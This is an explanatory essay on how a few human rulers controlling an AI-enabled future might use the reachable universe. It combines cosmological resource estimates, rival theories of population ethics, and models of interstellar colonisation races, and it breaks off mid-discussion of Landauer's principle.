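# Would a few human rulers fill the universe with happy minds or keep it small?

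## The question and the resources at stake

Philosophers and AI researchers who think about the far future sometimes ask what a person would do with control over everything a civilisation can reach. Such a person might fill the galaxies with happy people, or live very well in one palace and leave the rest of the galaxies unused. On some moral theories, few things about a human-ruled future matter as much as this choice.

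An early version of the question comes from a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog. They disagreed about how suddenly a self-improving AI might gain power over the world. Yudkowsky, who felt accused of wanting to take over the world, asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. This hypothetical power would work with perfect precision and no side effects, and its only limit would be that the numbers must be finite. Its owner would have no need to crush enemies or watch for rebels, and could not avoid the problem by doing nothing, since that is also a choice. Yudkowsky argued that someone who would create a quadrillion people has to explain why they would not create a quintillion, and so on for any larger number. When creating people takes no effort, he argued, it is not enough to answer "more",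 and the owner has to say what makes a single life worth living. Hanson replied that he would make no sudden moves and would think very carefully first.

Yudkowsky was asking what one *should* do, which is a separate question from what people *would* do, and the latter is partly empirical. A ruler here is a person who has secure control, alone or with a few others, over all or most of the resources a civilisation can reach. A ruler would start out with evolved values, the desires that natural selection left in humans, such as those for sex, children, status, company and comfort. Humans acquired these desires while living in small groups, and it is far from obvious that any of them keeps growing with the number of galaxies available.

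For most of history the question had little practical importance, because no ruler could do without other people. Dictators have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace all their human personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed humans to take part. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that surveillance is not enforcement, and that an autocrat's henchmen can still shirk or defect. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, expects the autocrat to end up at the mercy of a few engineers. Both objections apply as long as AI systems need people to carry out orders and human experts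 to maintain them, and Gunitsky limits the point about engineers to the foreseeable future. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That number assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut estimates.

### How much a ruler could reach

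Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so there are galaxies that nothing leaving Earth today could ever catch. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out where the limit lies. The trick is to measure distance on a grid that stretches along with space, so that the galaxies stay roughly where they are on it. A ray of light then covers less and less of the grid each year, because every square keeps getting longer. If $a(t)$ is the scale of space at time $t$ relative to today, and $c$ is the speed of light, the farthest point that light leaving now ($t_0$) can reach is at a distance of

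$$r = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), dark energy has a constant density and drives the expansion, so cosmic distances eventually double about every 12 billion years. The integrand therefore shrinks fast enough for the integral to have a finite value, 16.5 billion light years.

Ord uses an estimate of galaxy density to calculate that the sphere holds 17.5 billion galaxies. He rounds this to 20 billion because the density is uncertain, and puts the number of stars between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$. The sphere, which is the reachable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, but more than two for every person now alive.

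A ruler would probably get less. The figure of 20 billion galaxies assumes travel at nearly the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships that averaged a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or roughly 20 million galaxies. It is also unclear how much of the matter would be usable. About 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma spread very thinly between the galaxies.

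The cosmology is less settled than it was when Ord wrote. *DESI*, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, maps galaxies to measure how the expansion has changed over time. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combines DESI's data with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow and, using a simple formula for how dark energy changes, reports a deviation from ΛCDM of about three standard deviations. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a model that allows dark energy to weaken. Within that model, and given the chosen data and starting assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses. If something like this model is right, researchers would have to redo Ord's count, and any project a ruler started would have to end before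 the collapse.

### How many lives it could hold

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). They cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom takes the supercluster to have about $10^{13}$ stars. If an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ at once.

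The larger estimate is for digital minds. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and that, for the sake of the argument, has experiences that can go well or badly. Bostrom takes one published figure for the computing power that a planet-sized machine could draw from a star, $10^{42}$ operations per second, and divides it by a typical estimate for the human brain, $10^{17}$ operations per second. Multiplying by the number of stars gives

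$$10^{13} \times \frac{10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds running at once. With a century as the length of a life, this is also the number of potential lives lost for each century that nobody settles the supercluster.

The digital estimate depends on several assumptions. Engineers must be able to build such machines, using a molecular nanotechnology that does not yet exist, and simulating the minds' surroundings must take little extra computation. No other civilisation can have settled the supercluster first. The most important assumption is that a computer doing the work of a brain would have experiences. If it would not, the estimate drops from $10^{38}$ to $10^{23}$. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely arrange minimally good conditions. However, a ruler able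 to arrange those conditions might not care to.

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) gives later figures for the whole reachable universe, quoting an update that Bostrom published in 2014 and adding an independent estimate.

| Estimate | Region and period | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Virgo Supercluster, per century | $10^{23}$ | $10^{38}$ |
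| Bostrom's 2014 update | everything reachable, whole future | $10^{35}$ | $10^{58}$ |
| Newberry | reachable universe, whole future | about $10^{45}$ | about $10^{54}$ |

In the last two rows, Newberry's total is ten orders of magnitude higher than Bostrom's for biological lives and four orders lower for digital ones. Bostrom's biological figure assumes only a billion people per star per century, which is less than almost any estimate of how many people the Earth alone can support. Newberry starts with about 11 billion people on Earth and scales up by the Sun's output, which is roughly two billion times the energy that sustains life here. That gives about 20 quintillion people per star. For digital minds, Newberry assumes that each uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and that only 1% of the starlight is available to them. Both of Newberry's totals assume that the civilisation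 lasts for roughly a trillion years.

None of these exponents is precise enough to rely on by itself, but even the lowest of the whole-future figures is $10^{24}$ times the number of people who have lived so far, which is about 100 billion, or $10^{11}$. Bostrom's two rows estimate how many people *could* exist, and no physical law requires anyone to create them.

### Why the numbers matter on the total view

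How much hangs on a ruler's choice depends on how one values extra people. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. In symbols, the value of an outcome with $N$ lives is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the welfare in the life of person $i$. It is positive for a life worth living, zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and negative for a life worse than that. Each new life with positive welfare raises the total, however many others there are. Rival theories of population ethics, some of which give no credit for creating happy people, can rank the same outcomes quite differently.

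Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that a small group could make up for its size by living extraordinarily well. He notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means, but that future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by expanding a person's mind and prolonging their life for perhaps billions of subjective years. Suppose a court of a thousand people lived a billion years each, with every century as good as an ordinary good life. Together they would have the welfare of ten billion such lives. That is more than the number of people now alive, but it falls short of $10^{35}$ lives by a factor of $10^{25}$. Expanding their minds would narrow the gap, but to close it, each century would have to contain something like $10^{25}$ times the well-being of an ordinary good life.

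A future can therefore seem excellent to the people living in it and still, on the total view, have only a small fraction of the value it could have had. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, makes a more general version of this point about a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's but without its worst faults and with plenty of what people currently want. The improvement from the present to that utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from there to the best achievable futures. MacAskill lists the concentration of human power among the risks that look promising to work on.

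### Four things a ruler might do with it

A ruler could create *many flourishing minds*, meaning new people, biological or digital, whose lives go well for them. They need not resemble or serve the ruler, or even know that the ruler exists. Bostrom had this generous use of the resources in mind when he wrote of worthwhile lives going to waste.

A ruler could also create *many copies or admirers of the ruler*. A vain enough person might want a trillion versions of themselves, or a galaxy of subjects to adore them. The population could then be as large as in the generous case, though the minds would exist for the ruler's sake. On the total view, this motive doesn't matter, and if the copies enjoy their lives, their welfare counts in full. A ruler might well want his copies to be happy, since he would think of them as himself. Admirers are more likely to suffer, because a ruler who creates them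 cares about the worship. If they can be miserable and still worship, a vast number of them could make total welfare negative, so the size of the population doesn't show whether the outcome is good.

Another possibility is *a small court with the rest hoarded*. The ruler lives among a limited number of people but sends out machines to claim the galaxies, using whatever resources that takes, and stores the matter and energy. This may be less wasteful than it sounds, because the least energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the background radiation will be at a trillionth of its current temperature, so the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation. Hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures, and Ord mentions that Hanson and others have questioned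 the scheme. Still, the ruler or an heir can later put the hoard to any use, including a home for digital minds, so this option suits a ruler who wants to follow Hanson's advice and think first.

The remaining possibility is *a small court with the rest left untouched*, in which no ships leave. Courtiers might never notice the difference from hoarding, but the option of using the other galaxies gradually disappears, because around three a year move permanently out of reach. That is about one part in five billion of the total. By Ord's figures, a ruler could wait a million years and lose only 0.02% of the total, while waiting a billion years would lose about a fifth. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Milky Way and its immediate neighbours would remain within reach, 55 galaxies out of 20 billion. Other civilisations, if there are any, might settle some of the lost ones.

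## What a small court and a full universe are worth on rival theories

Three imagined futures make the stakes easier to compare. In future A, the ruler keeps a court of a million people, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, and leaves everything else untouched. In future B, the ruler fills the reachable universe with $10^{30}$ people at welfare 50. In future C, the ruler hoards 99% of the resources and gives 1% to others, enough for $10^{28}$ people at welfare 50. The population in B is a conservative assumption, since Bostrom's 2014 figure for biological lives alone is a hundred thousand times larger.

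The units of welfare are arbitrary. Here 50 stands for a very good life and 100 for one that is twice as good.

On the total view, ignoring the ruler's own welfare, A is worth $10^6 \times 100 = 10^8$, B is worth $5 \times 10^{31}$ and C is worth $5 \times 10^{29}$. B is worth $5 \times 10^{23}$ times as much as A, and C is worth $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as much.

Two million new people at welfare 50 would be worth as much as the whole court and would need only $2 \times 10^{-24}$ of the resources. Making every courtier ten times better off would add as much value as creating another 18 million such people. For the court to match C, each courtier would need a welfare of $5 \times 10^{23}$. The share of resources that goes to new minds therefore matters far more than how well the court lives.

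Other theories give quite different scores. The numbers below are comparable along each row, but not between rows.

| View | A: small court | B: full universe | C: 99% hoarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $10^8$ | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | $5 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Average | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Critical level of 60 | $4 \times 10^7$ | $-10^{31}$ | $-10^{29}$ |
| Person-affecting (new people only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
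| Value of numbers levels off | 0.01 | 50 | 50 |

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The simple case for the total view, as Greaves puts it in *Population axiology*, is that lives worth living are good things and more of a good thing is generally better. The extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive, and they need not take anything from anyone else.

The best-known objection to ranking futures by total welfare is the repugnant conclusion, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) quotes his claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". For example, if welfare per person in B fell from 50 to 0.001, the total would still be $10^{27}$, or $10^{19}$ times the value of the court.

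The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument for this conclusion that does not assume the total view. The first step adds a million people at welfare 10 to the court of a million at welfare 100, without affecting the court. The added lives are worth living and nobody loses, so this does not seem to make things worse. The second step puts all two million people at 56, which raises the average from 55 and removes the inequality. If both steps are acceptable, two million people at 56 are better than one million at 100. Repeating the steps leads to a huge population with lives barely worth living. One way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that populations of different sizes are always comparable.

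In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill also objects that ranking gambles by expected total welfare is fanatical. Anyone who ranks them this way must prefer a one-in-$10^{20}$ chance of B, with nothing otherwise, to a guarantee of A, because the gamble's expected value is $5 \times 10^{11}$, or 5,000 times the value of the court.

### The average view and the problem of the dead

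The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, which lets it avoid the repugnant conclusion. It ranks A first, with an average of 100, against 50 for B and C. But it would rank a ruler living alone at welfare 101 above A's court of a million. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) note in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that the average view ranks a single person above a population of any size if that person is even trivially better off than everyone in it.

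The view can also count adding a miserable life as an improvement. Two people with welfare 6 and −14 have an average of −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average, even though that person's life is worse than no experience at all.

A's victory also depends on leaving out everyone who has already died. Suppose, for illustration, that those hundred billion or so people had an average welfare of 10. Counting them in both futures gives an average of 10.0009 for A and still almost exactly 50 for B, so B wins. If their average had been 60, A would win again. The ranking therefore depends on how happy the dead were, even though they are the same in both futures and the ruler can do nothing for them.

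*Separability* is the principle that if a group exists and is equally well off whichever option is chosen, the ranking of the options should not depend on the group's welfare or even on its existence. Blackorby and colleagues defend the principle with the case of a space colony that has permanently lost contact with Earth. It seems odd that the colonists should need to know how many people live on Earth, and how happy they are, before choosing between policies. They couldn't find out, and similarly, hardly anyone knows much about the welfare of the long dead.

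From this modest-looking principle they derive a strong result. Define a population's *critical level* as the welfare at which adding one more person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. Suppose this level is $c$ for one population. By separability, the people already in the population are irrelevant to whether the addition is an improvement, so the level must be $c$ for every other population too. Together with a few basic axioms, including that all people count equally and that it is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, this leaves only one family of theories. Its simplest members have the form

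$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - c)$$

With $c = 0$, this is the total view. Other members of the family give extra weight to people who are badly off, but all of them add up each life's separate contribution. Value is therefore proportional to population if welfare per person stays the same. Separable theories can differ on whether a universe of new people is good or bad, but on all of them the stakes grow with the number of people, unless each life contributes exactly zero. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, had already reached the same family from a narrower axiom about the dead. Their framework also rules out giving people less weight merely because they live later, so a mind a billion years from now would count in full.

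Giving up separability may not make much practical difference. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when enough people exist regardless of the choice, the average view ranks options almost as a critical-level view does, with the critical level set at the average welfare of this background population. They argue that the background population, which may include animals and distant aliens as well as past humans, is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than any population our descendants could create. With a background average of 10, the average view would favour B over A by a factor of more than $10^{23}$. But nobody knows the average welfare of aliens or of most animals that have ever lived, and the ranking flips if the background average is above 50.

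### Critical levels

Critical-level views keep separability and avoid the repugnant conclusion by setting $c$ above zero, so a life has to be better than barely worth living before it improves the world. With $c = 60$, each person in B contributes −10, so B is worth $-10^{31}$, which is worse than nothing. C is a hundred times less bad, so hoarding is better than filling the universe. With $c = 40$, B would be worth $+10^{31}$. Whether a full universe is good or bad therefore depends entirely on whether its people live above or below $c$, and nobody knows how to set $c$ precisely.

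The drawback is that such views rank some populations of miserable people above larger populations of happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. With the level at 60, a million people at welfare −100 have a value of $-1.6 \times 10^8$. That is far better than the value of B, even though everyone in B has a very good life.

Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback. They reply that, on a critical-level view, we should already avoid creating all those people below the line. If an option with average welfare above the line is available, as A is here, we should never choose to create the million miserable people. They also prove that, given their basic axioms, no theory can at once avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, rank options independently of the welfare of unaffected people, and never count the addition of a miserable life as an improvement.

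Greaves explains that choosing the level poses a dilemma. A low level implies something close to the repugnant conclusion, with huge numbers of people just above the level. Parfit (2016) thought this would be significantly less repugnant if those lives were "reasonably good". Raising the level means that adding better and better lives makes an outcome worse. A variant in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* replaces the level with a range. On critical-range views, adding a life inside the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one. If the range ran from 0 to 60, B would be neither better nor worse than an empty universe, nor exactly as good.

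### Person-affecting views

Someone who never exists has no interests, so it is hard to see how anyone could gain by being created. Person-affecting views build on this thought. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

On such a view, the $10^{30}$ happy people in B add nothing, and what matters is how the ruler treats people already alive. If the courtiers in A are among them, their welfare counts, and so does that of the billions outside the palace. A ruler who looked after everyone now living and then let humanity die out would have wasted nothing. EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, points out that if these views are true, a supposed major benefit of preventing human extinction is no benefit.

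Strict neutrality would apply to miserable people too, so a ruler could create $10^{30}$ people in agony without making the world worse. Almost nobody accepts that, and many defenders instead adopt an *asymmetry*: creating miserable people is bad, but creating happy people is not good. They then have to explain why the misery in a possible life is a reason not to create it when the happiness in one is no reason to create it. The asymmetry also means that B would be worse than an empty universe if even one person in $10^{20}$ were miserable, because there would be ten billion miserable people and the happiness of the others could not make up for their misery.

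Neutrality is also hard to state consistently. Suppose the ruler could create the same people at welfare 50 or at welfare 100. If creating them at either level is exactly as good as not creating them, then the two options are equally good, even though they would all be better off at 100. Defenders can reply that "neutral" means only "neither better nor worse", not "equally good", but they then have to give up the assumption that all outcomes are comparable.

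### Views on which numbers matter less and less

Between the total and average views lie *variable-value* theories, on which extra people add a lot to a small population and very little to a large one. Greaves gives the motivation: one more good life seems to matter more if only ten people will ever live than if a hundred billion will. A simple version is

$$V = \bar{w} \times \frac{n}{n + 10^{10}}$$

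where $\bar{w}$ is average welfare and $n$ is the number of people. The fraction is close to zero for small populations and approaches 1 for large ones. A scores about 0.01 and B about 50, so B's lead falls from $5 \times 10^{23}$ to about 5,000. C scores almost exactly the same as B, and the ruler who hoards 99% of the universe loses only about one part in $10^{18}$ of the value. A court of ten billion people at welfare 100, roughly one crowded planet, would match the full universe.

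These results depend heavily on the constant $10^{10}$, which is arbitrary. If it were $10^{30}$, B's lead would be back at $2.5 \times 10^{23}$. Blackorby and colleagues object that any theory of this kind has to give moral significance to particular population sizes, and they find it hard to imagine choosing those sizes without looking at how many people the universe can hold.

Average welfare times $n$ is total welfare, so $V$ is the total divided by $n + 10^{10}$, which is what the average would be if ten billion extra people with neutral lives existed. The theory therefore shares problems with the average view. Once B exists, adding more people at welfare 40 makes things worse, and adding enough of them is worse than adding a few people in agony.

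In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how theories of value affect the chance of a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. A theory is *bounded* if it limits how much value a world can contain, and *unbounded* otherwise. The most plausible unbounded theories are linear in resources, like the total view. On these theories, a superb civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, and C would achieve at most 1%. Even B could fall far short, because the best uses of matter and energy may produce much more value per unit than almost any others. If some other kind of mind could get ten times as much welfare from the same resources, B would achieve at most a tenth of the possible value.

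Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded theories are no easier to satisfy than unbounded ones. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, including regions that nobody from Earth will ever see, humanity can move the total only a short way along the curve that relates resources to value. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the value humanity adds is still almost proportional to the resources it uses.

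The bound could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on whether the theory adds up goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, or subtracts the bads from the goods first. If one person in $10^{20}$ in B has a welfare of −50, the levelling-off formula gives about 50 for the happy people and, applied separately, −25 for the ten billion miserable ones. This tiny group therefore halves the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar result, with one part in $10^{22}$ of the resources going to bad ends.

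Subtracting first avoids this, but then a tiny change in the balance can transform the verdict. If happiness elsewhere exactly offset a million galaxies of suffering, adding one pleasant society around a single star would turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible theories are easy to satisfy. Their argument covers only theories that can rank every pair of outcomes and put numbers on the differences, which excludes person-affecting views on which some outcomes can't be compared.

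MacAskill's own proposal, the saturation view, is a bounded theory on which an experience adds less value the more similar experiences already exist. In a toy version with nine types of experience, a world with any number of copies of one type can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, each type covers only a tiny part of the range, so a galaxy of happy copies of a vain ruler would be worth a minute fraction of a galaxy of different people. MacAskill reports an objection from Elliott Thornley that replacing uniform lives with varied ones can make one person's life worse without making anyone else's better.

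Someone unsure which theory is right could weight each one by how likely it seems. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours whatever the total and critical-level views recommend, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false. But with the numbers used here, the two views disagree about B. If both measure value in the same welfare units, B is better than nothing unless the critical-level view, with its level of 60, seems more than five times as likely as the total view. Moorhouse and MacAskill caution that there are several ways to put theories on a common scale, and the choice can reverse the advice.

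### A universe of miserable minds

Suppose the ruler fills the universe with $10^{30}$ minds at welfare −50, perhaps as tormented worshippers or overworked servants. The total view gives $-5 \times 10^{31}$ and the critical-level view gives $-1.1 \times 10^{32}$. The average and the levelling-off formula both give −50. A person-affecting view with the asymmetry counts each life as a loss. The small court is better on all of these theories, and only strict neutrality about creating people gives no reason against creating these minds.

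The theories differ on how much the scale of the cruelty matters. On the levelling-off formula, a trillion minds at −50 score −49.5, so increasing their number to $10^{30}$ makes almost no difference. The saturation view has a related difficulty, which MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem, because once there is enough suffering, more of the same kind adds very little badness. Forethought treats the way the saturation view handles very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

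Exploited minds need not be miserable. A ruler could design servants who enjoy their work just enough to have a welfare of 1. On the total view, $10^{30}$ of them would be worth $10^{22}$ times as much as the court, and the levelling-off formula also ranks them above it. The average view ranks them far below the court, and a critical-level view with the level set at 60 counts them as a catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do the work. The formulas here leave that out because they count only welfare.

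A small court can also be bad. Two servants at welfare −50 for each courtier at 100 would bring A's total to zero. In a full universe, B's total would turn negative if one mind in a hundred had a welfare of −5,000. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should get between four and ten times as much weight as happiness. At ten times, B would be worse than nothing if more than one mind in eleven had a welfare of −50.

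## What it would cost a ruler to fill the universe, or to hoard it

Filling the universe would take very little of what a ruler already has. The usual plan relies on von Neumann probes, machines that land near a star, build copies of themselves from the material there and launch the copies towards other stars. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) builds on an earlier model in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send such probes to every reachable galaxy.

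A bigger worry is that generosity might slow a civilisation's expansion. If one civilisation spends resources on making people happy while another only expands, the second might take almost everything. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, examined this worry in 2012.

### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Shulman imagined two civilisations that start out near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty reachable universe. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare, or even produce misery. If the Locusts were bound to win, nobody could do much about the waste. But an even split could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

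Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can act the same way until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then start making people happy. Their one handicap is the extra data their probes have to carry. Any probe needs an AI to run it, maps of the sky and a huge library of technology, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create happy lives at the end, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to this data. The data may be a tiny part of the probe's mass compared with the equipment for building, navigation and defence. Shulman therefore put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion.

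When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Sandberg gives a rule for such races. Over a distance $L$, a ship with the higher speed $v_2$ overtakes one with speed $v_1$ if it leaves less than

$$d = L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right)$$

later. At nearly the speed of light, Shulman's numbers make $d$ about four days, so Eudaimonians who launched a week early would win. Sandberg also finds that the richer of two groups can beat the other to every target, by sending probes of the same mass with more energy behind them, at least until both reach the highest speed a probe can survive. Wealth and timing matter far more than the extra data.

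The expansion of space puts everything beyond about 16.5 billion light years out of reach, so the race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts ends before their difference in speed can add up to much. If the race had no end, even a tiny handicap would be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before then.

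The instructions might also drift over billions of years, as genes do. Shulman answered that computers can resist mutation much better than animals can. The simplest method is to keep several copies of the instructions and go with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a vote among three copies fails about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. *AGI and Lock-in*, a later work that Shulman co-wrote, points out that this depends on the errors being independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the copies have to be kept in many places. None of this helps if the original instructions were wrong, or if an AI's goals change as it learns more about the world, which *AGI and Lock-in* treats as a separate problem.

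The Locusts might burn whole solar systems to speed up their leading probes very slightly. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do the same as long as it won them more resources than it used. They would have less reason to as unclaimed galaxies ran out, and they would not burn the last stars they settled because there would be no more galaxies to race for.

### What competition leaves behind

The idea of burning whole star systems for speed comes from Hanson's earlier work on colonisation. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who make many short hops from star to star. Their values vary, each colony acts independently, and nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star. Suppose each colony launches $N$ seeds, and $A$ seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey. A colony then has on average

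$$G = \frac{N}{A}$$

successors. If $G$ were above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could give up a few successors in exchange for speed, by leaving a little earlier or flying a little farther, and would pull ahead of everyone else. The front is stable only when $G = 1$. Colonies there put all they can into seeds, and on average just one seed per colony survives.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) compares the regions behind the colonization front to a forest after a wildfire, with the kindling gone and the tree trunks largely untouched. He adds that these regions would fill with life if colonies left even a tiny fraction of their resources to settlers who stayed put. Competition selects only weakly against such settlers, and an established colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need.

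Hanson largely accepted Shulman's argument, provided that the Eudaimonians controlled a large part of the early frontier and competed as aggressively as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind for it to matter. That takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a good reply if the builders can make an AI do what they intend. The number of generations also matters. As Sandberg notes, selection would act over many generations in Hanson's short hops, but over only a few if probes fly straight to distant galaxies.

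### Who would pay for happy strangers

Another commenter doubted that anyone would send Eudaimonian probes. Happy minds in distant galaxies do not benefit the sender, and probes that only reproduce would be easier to build.

Shulman answered that launching the first probes would take a huge mobilisation of resources, and that pure replicators are not an exciting cause. Colonies could offer their founders scientific information, some protection and, if close enough, materials. The commenter was sceptical about the materials, but agreed that self-interested investors might pay for simulations of themselves in private utopias, which might contain other minds that suffer. Shulman replied that people like to create happiness when it is cheap and to cover their moral bases, much as they buy carbon offsets or once bought indulgences from the Catholic Church. As long as private property continued,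 a passionate minority could pay for enough happiness to outweigh a much larger amount of suffering. The commenter had found most people frustratingly indifferent to suffering created this indirectly.

Shulman's answer is much weaker if there is only one ruler. Among billions of property owners, a few would almost certainly want to create happy minds, and in an empty universe a small share of the wealth could support a great many. A single ruler might not care about happy strangers at all. The demand for carbon offsets suggests that many people will pay a little to ease their conscience, but someone who has seized control of everything may not have a typical conscience.

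### A ruler without rivals

In other ways, having one ruler makes things easier. Hanson says that if a strong central government kept all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years, they could expand as slowly as they liked. The government would have to be in control before the first fast ships escaped, because threats and rewards sent after them would arrive too late to affect the frontier. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that once one group is dominant and has loyal AI systems, it is implausible that a new technology would let a powerless faction overtake it.

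Unless there are aliens, competition would then not force the ruler to do anything. To create happy minds, the ruler would give up whatever else the same resources could have done for them. Most pleasures would use very few resources, though how quickly a ruler loses interest in having more depends on the ruler's preferences. The strongest competing use is probably the ruler's own survival, since a mind needs energy for as long as it lives.

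Suppose the ruler's mind runs on 20 watts, like a human brain, and the ruler can turn a whole star like the Sun into energy. The star would yield

$$E = mc^2 = (2 \times 10^{30}\ \text{kg}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s})^2 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{47}\ \text{J}$$

and at 20 watts this would last

$$t = \frac{1.8 \times 10^{47}\ \text{J}}{20\ \text{W}} = 9 \times 10^{45}\ \text{s} \approx 3 \times 10^{38}\ \text{years}.$$

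One star could run a single digital mind for about $3 \times 10^{38}$ years, more than $10^{28}$ times the current age of the universe. If the ruler shared the star with a court of digital minds, a million in all, each would have $3 \times 10^{32}$ years. A ruler who wanted only a trillion years would need just seven tonnes of matter.

Nobody knows how to turn a whole star into energy. According to Ord, stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole can convert 5.7% of its mass into energy. At 5.7%, the star would still sustain the ruler for $1.6 \times 10^{37}$ years.

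For a ruler who wants to live a very long time, hardware may eventually be a bigger problem than fuel. Protons might decay, though not for at least $10^{34}$ years, and that would destroy any computer made of ordinary matter. With perfect conversion of mass to energy, about twelve times the mass of the Earth would power a 20-watt brain for $10^{34}$ years. The ruler can therefore keep one star and give away the rest.

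A ruler who wants the *longest possible* life never reaches that point. A second star doubles the time the fuel lasts, and so does going from a billion stars to two billion. If the decay of matter limits the time available, the ruler can use the extra energy to run faster and fit more experience into that time. Giving away 1% of their usable fuel would lose them 1% of their life, however much fuel they had.

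This motive for hoarding exists only because nobody can live forever on a finite supply of energy. In a scheme the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979, which *Scientific Eschatology* describes, living things would alternate between activity and hibernation, and so experience an infinite amount of time while using a finite amount of energy. If that worked, even a ruler who wanted to live forever could stop collecting stars. But *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that a civilisation can only ever obtain a finite amount of energy in a universe like ours, whose expansion is speeding up. The universe also has a lowest temperature, which sets a minimum amount of energy for each step of thought that a mind can't reverse.

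### Waiting for a colder universe

A hoarder might do better still by leaving the fuel alone for a while. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced aliens might be doing this already, which would explain why nobody has seen any. They called it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The idea builds on the falling cost of erasing information as the universe cools. By Landauer's principle, that cost is at least

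$$E = kT \ln 2$$

per bit, where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid many erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

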